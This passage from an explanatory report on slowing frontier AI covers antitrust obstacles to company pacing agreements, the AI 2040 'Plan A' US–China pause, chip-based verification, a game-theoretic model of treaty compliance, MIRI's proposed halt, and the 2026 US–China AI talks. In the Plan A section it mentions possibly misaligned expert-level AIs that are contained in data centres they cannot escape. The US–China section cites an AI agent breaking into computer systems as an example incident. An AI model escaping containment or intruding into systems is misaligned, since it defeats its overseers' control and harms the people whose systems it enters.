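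| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier | No use in capability research for 14 days | Anthropic, possibly METR | None announced |
| Embedded evaluators | None | None | Outside staff inside the company | Published findings, with redactions |
| White House accord | None | None | An external auditor for each company | The company's board has to see that problems get fixed |

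### Why antitrust law gets in the way

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among AI companies to develop models more slowly could count as restricting output, one of the things the law most clearly forbids competitors from agreeing to do.

If the only purpose of such an agreement is to restrict output, it is illegal per se, which means a court won't consider any justification for it. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks even a compelling safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement of the first kind.

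Even the rule of reason may not help much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and said that an argument against competition itself should be made to Congress. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down by arguing that racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

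The wording and content of an agreement also matter. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow capabilities with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much easier to defend, but it does not limit pace. Common safety standards fall between the two. They can delay a dangerous model, but their purpose is to make products safer, and companies in many industries develop such standards together.

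Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance face lower damages if they lose an antitrust suit. This could protect a joint safety laboratory. But the act generally doesn't cover promises to restrict the members' other research, so it probably wouldn't protect an agreement to limit each company's own work on capabilities.

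The Defense Production Act may help companies agree to slow down, though it is a poor fit for ordering them to. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But Congress created it to help meet defence needs, and a court might not accept that slower AI development is one of them.

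Companies that want more legal certainty could ask the Justice Department to state in a letter whether it would challenge a particular agreement, although the letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are lawful. Amodei suggests that the government could mediate between the companies or waive antitrust restrictions. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. To make it harder for companies to use the exemption to fix prices, it might cover only agreed safety limits, require government supervision and expire after a few years.

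Informal encouragement from officials would not give the companies immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity from government employees' knowledge or tacit approval of their scheme. The companies that signed the White House accord therefore can't rely on Trump's signature if they use their meetings to agree on a slower pace. Alberto reports that Trump has rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, so formal help from his administration is unlikely for now.

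Antitrust law is only a partial excuse for inaction, though. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News. Each company can decide on its own to admit evaluators, improve its security or delay a model. Companies can also jointly ask Congress to limit them all, because antitrust law generally permits such lobbying.

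### Commitments that need no agreement

A company is generally allowed to copy what a rival does as long as the two haven't agreed on it, so restraint can spread by example. In his second essay, Amodei argues that competition for staff already works this way. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In his experience, those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic. This kind of copying also seems better suited to practices that are easy to adopt than to a long delay, which could make a rival lose its place at the frontier.

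A promise to stop competing could go much further. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

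In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with capability range and enmity both set to 1, the probability of disaster falls from 67 percent to 50 percent when one of three teams joins another. However, pooled compute could speed up capability research, as it could in a single Western project, so the joining team's assistance needs to go into safety work if it is also meant to buy time.

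The promise has weaknesses as a restraint. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close that rival was to AGI, and nobody outside the company could enforce the promise. A company that expected help once it was clearly ahead might have more reason to race for the lead. Antitrust authorities could also review the help if it involved a merger or a joint project.

OpenAI showed no public sign of acting on the clause in 2026. It continued to compete with Anthropic, and when Amodei called for a slower pace, Altman offered to match his evaluators but not to assist a rival. The promise would probably no longer influence OpenAI near the end of a race, because the company now has investors and customers who expect it to win.

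### Whether pacing protects the incumbents

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that if only companies with large legal teams can afford to comply, today's leading companies would be able to write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto.

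The leading companies have an interest in such rules. A team of evaluators and a long risk report cost a large company a small part of its revenue, but they could be a serious burden for a newcomer. If the companies also chose the common tests, they could pick ones their own models already passed. And if they agreed on an absolute limit on compute just above what they already used, they would hardly have to slow down.

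But a limit on pace can also work against the leaders. A waiting period like Anthropic's applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so a company further behind could use its newest model for research at once and catch up. Google, one of Anthropic's rivals, released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei's position on legislation also differs from what a company seeking protection would want. In passages quoted by thezvi, he says that states should remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and that companies that comply with a federal law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

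None of this proves his motives are purely about safety, and the rules could protect incumbents whatever his motives were. Whether they do depends largely on how lawmakers write them. Newcomers would have little to complain about if the waiting period applied only at the frontier and the leading companies didn't choose the auditor. Public funding for audits of smaller developers would also help. Le Pogam's worry about the regulator is harder to answer, because officials could abuse a power to extend the waiting period for political ends, just as they could abuse a limit on assessed risk. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring officials to publish their reasons for each extension and by allowing a quick appeal to a court.

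## Restraint agreed among states

A US law, or an agreement among US companies, would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so slowing both countries requires an agreement between their governments. Each government will join only if it expects mutual restraint to turn out better than mutual racing, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt. It must also believe it could detect a secret advance by the other side and respond in time. Otherwise, it may keep racing even if it would prefer a joint pause.

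In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause by both countries, with safety research continuing, leaves a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, hardly better than the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can go on without letting the follower overtake, and after 24 months the risk is 7 percent.

These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country completes takeoff. If the danger continues until both finish, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 percent risk, largely because the follower does less safety research. An agreement therefore has to cover safety work as well as speed.

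### What Plan A proposes

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises it as a call to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, presents it as a proposal rather than a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

In Plan A, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains why China might sign. China's leaders would share American fears about losing control of AI, and an enforced tie would improve China's position because it is behind.

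Neither government would have to trust the other. They would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them. Inspectors would then trace the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of them in total. Finally, the governments would move the existing chips into licensed data centres that both sides can audit.

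Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models in these data centres, but only up to a capability ceiling. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same rate until 2035. During the pause, large numbers of expert-level AIs would work on alignment while people and other AIs watched them closely. Because these AIs might not be fully aligned, the AI Futures Project relies on keeping them inside data centres they can't escape from, which it expects to work for expert-level AI but not for superintelligence.

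The plan ends the pause after five years because waiting is also dangerous. Astral Codex Ten mentions that arms-control agreements eventually collapse, that a government could use hidden chips to build a dangerous system, and that better chips and algorithms will one day let people train such systems on hardware too small to track. Other threats, such as engineered pandemics, would continue during the pause.

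The plan also opens up research. In the version that the *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends, the public could immediately see almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs. This is mainly meant to help governments and companies make better decisions, but also to make it harder for them to abuse their power. Openness would also ease competition between companies, since none could profit for long from a secret discovery.

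### How inspectors could check

Most proposals start with chips because frontier AI needs so many of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes between controlling where chips go and having manufacturers build monitoring or restrictions into them. Satellite images can help find large data centres, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how well they can track construction and operation. But the images can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

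To check for forbidden training, inspectors could have a data centre record its work, then repeat a random sample of it on a computer they trust. If the results don't match the records, something is wrong. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs concealed forbidden training, inspectors who checked 300 random jobs would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300). This works only if the records cover every chip in the building, and the checks could expose companies' methods or their customers' data.

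*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rivals, starts from the fact that a government that cheats on an agreement wants to avoid being caught. Inspectors therefore don't need to make cheating impossible, because a moderate chance of detection can deter it if getting caught has serious consequences.

Some limits would be much harder to verify than others. Harack (2025) finds in *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Harack thinks research done now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a threat to security. The AI Futures Project's monitoring technology doesn't exist yet, though Astral Codex Ten expects it could be ready in one to two years.

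### Objections to Plan A

The most fundamental objection to Plan A is that the danger doesn't justify it. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The case for Plan A doesn't depend on that being inevitable, but the danger must be large enough to justify joint control of an entire industry.

Other critics share the AI Futures Project's fears but doubt that controlling chips is enough. One reader argued that researchers who remain free to publish may discover a far more efficient way to train AI, which could allow a dangerous system to run on modest hardware. Another feared that people could use published methods to improve open-weight models they already have. Governments can't withdraw knowledge once it is public, so this part of the plan is hard to correct if it proves to be a mistake. The AI Futures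 Project replies that the plan does slow algorithmic progress, partly because companies would gain less from new ideas they had to share.

If most progress in algorithms requires large experiments, control over chips also slows the spread of dangerous ideas. But if small teams can make the important discoveries, publishing research speeds up the people whom inspectors are least likely to find.

The plan also requires a great deal from governments. The scenario deliberately gives the United States unusually wise leaders, while other countries act in their own interests. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, describes it as something between science fiction and a draft treaty, and predicts that the real future will be harder to understand. The scenario therefore helps show what an agreement would have to contain, but it is little evidence that governments would reach one.

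### When a government would keep its promise

Gan studies this question with a game between two countries that are considering a pause. Each values survival at 1 and sole control over the future at another 4. If both stay in contention, each gets half of that control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does, and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The numbers are invented for illustration.

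A joint pause is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. The table gives one country's payoffs before the cost of monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country would cheat if nobody could detect it. Monitoring changes this. Suppose that inspectors find a secret programme at a rate of m per month, and that the other country has w months in which a response would still work. They catch the cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own development, and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. A country keeps its promise if

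2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

This simplifies to m × w ≥ 0.383, which corresponds to at least a 32 percent chance of being caught in time. The chance can be this low because a cheat gains only 0.7 by succeeding but loses 1.5 if caught.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 that it gains from a joint pause, so m can be at most 0.056. Combining the two conditions gives

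w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months

If the other country has less time than this to respond, deterring a cheat costs more than the agreement is worth.

A low detection rate may satisfy a government that cares only about incentives, but anyone who cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To catch nine out of ten such attempts at the start of the pause, inspectors would need m to be 0.19, more than three times what the countries would pay for. Even with enough monitoring, it remains an equilibrium for both countries to race, so signing the agreement doesn't by itself make either one confident that the other will comply.

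### Why time runs out

If a follower cheats during an agreed pause, the leader's time to respond is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more chips and catches up faster, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
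|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In the main example, cooperation is last worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

The countries could make the agreement last longer by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors verify it. In Gan's takeoff model, this removes 32 percent of the risk that remains after a 36-month pause. Gan applies the same reduction to the game, which lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. This makes the pause more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring. The next table shows how this and other changes affect the result.

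| Change from the main example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Equal, verified safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never begins |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 6.9 | 10.9 |
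| Follower copies less and does more research | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 8.9 | 10.8 |

Month 31.8 is the end of the period the game covers, not the point at which the agreement breaks down. The pause is due to end 4.2 months later, at month 36, and the follower would need all of that time to catch up. If it started any later, the leader would resume development first.

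The follower that copies less has compute closer to IFP's estimate for Chinese companies, so the main example may overstate how long a US–China agreement could last.

### What the game assumes

Gan fixes the leader's own time limit at twelve months, so the follower always has that long to respond if the leader cheats. If this period also shrinks as compute grows, and a leader needs twelve months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

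The game also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in Gan's takeoff model the leader can wait three years and still finish first. A temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it, for example in a military crisis.

The results change substantially if both governments believe the risks in Gan's takeoff model, under which a race at the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then be better off waiting than joining the race. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart wouldn't deter it. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation works from then until month 10.4. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the threat is credible from the start, but governments gain so little from the pause that cooperation ends almost immediately. Halving the cost of monitoring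 would extend cooperation to month 5.3.

Monitoring in the game costs money but reveals no secrets, although governments may fear losing secrets more than the expense. On the other hand, the countries make only one round of decisions. If they expected to renew the agreement repeatedly, each would have more to lose by cheating. The dates show which terms matter but are not forecasts of how long a treaty would survive.

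### Can Plan A last five years?

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, far beyond any date in Gan's main example. By Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time would be only about 1.2 months near the end of such a pause. Even if the leader could restart instantly, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. If restarting took the leader more than about five weeks, no amount of monitoring would be enough. This extrapolation assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months for five years, a roughly thousandfold increase.

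Plan A's pause begins with much more capable AI than Gan's example does, which makes research faster for a government that cheats. Unlike in that example, the two countries would also be at the same level, so any secret advance would put the cheat ahead immediately. Gan finds that cooperation between equals lasts until month 12.4 if a lead equal to twelve months of full-speed progress is decisive, and until month 22.8 if a decisive lead takes eighteen months of such progress.

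In Plan A's favour, a government could secretly use only the 1.5 percent of existing chips that inspectors hadn't found, whereas Gan's follower can use its own growing stock of compute. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with so few chips. That estimate depends on how many chips inspectors miss. If they missed 6 percent, and quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, the secret project would work twice as fast.

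A government could also expel the inspectors and seize the audited data centres in its territory. Other countries would know at once, but the government would control a huge stock of chips. Plan A's chance of lasting five years may therefore depend more on how quickly the other country could respond to an open breach than on whether inspectors could detect a secret one.

An agreement could avoid much of this danger by limiting chip production. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks during a pause only because compute grows, so it would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Under Plan A, however, compute would grow enormously, which would make the plan's economic benefits possible. Some readers prefer a version of the plan that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms improve slowly.

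### A treaty that inspectors could verify

The AI Futures Project expects agreements to decay partly because of what happened to nuclear arms control. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, came into force in 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons.

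The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under the New START treaty. While the inspections continued, the United States judged that Russia was complying. The two countries stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

The record shows that hostile powers can inspect some of each other's most sensitive sites for years, but that a political conflict can end the inspections even if they work. The United States could tolerate almost three years without inspections because it had satellites and its own nuclear arsenal, and because Russia couldn't quickly build enough missiles to change the balance. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated after two years would catch up in less than six months, so a similar gap in inspections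 could decide the outcome.

A 1989 US government assessment, which Gan cites, distinguished collecting information about cheating from judging whether it mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. For AI, the countermeasure might be a plan to restart development, with staff and data centres assigned to it in advance. But a country that is visibly ready to restart may look as if it intends to cheat.

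### An international halt

Governance researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, propose stopping much earlier. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans research towards superintelligence. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. Existing AI applications could continue in the meantime.

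The treaty would buy more time than Plan A because it has no fixed end and begins before AI reaches the level of top experts. It would also end the race at the frontier for as long as everyone complied. But MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that the treaty would forgo some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry, create some paths to authoritarian abuse, and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. They consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of a race.

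The AI Futures Project's main objection to a permanent halt is that it would eventually collapse and the race would resume. A hidden project would also be more valuable under a halt than under Plan A, where its rivals would have powerful AI too. One reader of the plan suggested dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. That would leave less compute for a renewed race, but it would also make even a small hidden stock of chips more valuable.

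MIRI's proposal and the AI Futures Project's Plan A differ most on dangerous research, which MIRI would ban and the AI Futures Project would publish. A ban makes more sense if a small team could discover a way to build superintelligence with few chips. Publication makes more sense if governments couldn't enforce a ban or might use the resulting secrecy to hide their own projects.

### Deterrence by sabotage

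In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a way to restrain rivals without a treaty, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". A country that tries to use AI to dominate others should expect them to sabotage its project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and in the worst case by attacking its data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed.

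The threat of attack could buy time by discouraging countries from sprinting to superintelligence, and an attack would delay the project it hit. The threat would also make a large lead less attractive, since the country ahead would become the main target. But countries wouldn't have to use the time for safety research, and they could continue to develop AI at any speed that didn't provoke an attack.

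Threatening to attack a rival's AI project might ease the competition over AI while making war more likely. Governments would have to judge from incomplete intelligence when a rival's project had become intolerable, and a mistaken attack could lead to a wider conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see into them. This last measure requires much of the access that inspectors would need under a treaty.

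Sabotage and inspections can support each other. Plan A includes a similar threat, to destroy the compute of a country that breaks the agreement. In Gan's game, the threat to restart fails if a race looks too dangerous. A government in that position might still be willing to disable a rival's data centres if it thought war less likely than an AI catastrophe.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about slowing it down. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China confirmed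 both steps.

The announcement gave no date for opening the channel, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). It also didn't specify which incidents the governments would report or what information they would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that the channel could be used if, for example, an AI agent broke into computer systems in either country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. The US bills that would require this had not passed when IFP reviewed them.

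In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI dialogue between the US and China had begun and that the two countries were still setting up the channel. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could later help define a common ceiling on capability, but exchanging methods doesn't let either country test the other's models.

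After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military operations without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This appears to extend a November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on that earlier agreement. The new agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but Bessent described no way to verify it and said it wouldn't affect the competition over AI.

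That competition intensified the same week, when the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on November 16 on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Plan A would require Trump or a later president to accept such rules by 2029.

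Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But he told a panel that the dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, VOA reports. By early December, the two governments had announced no limits on AI development and no inspections. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
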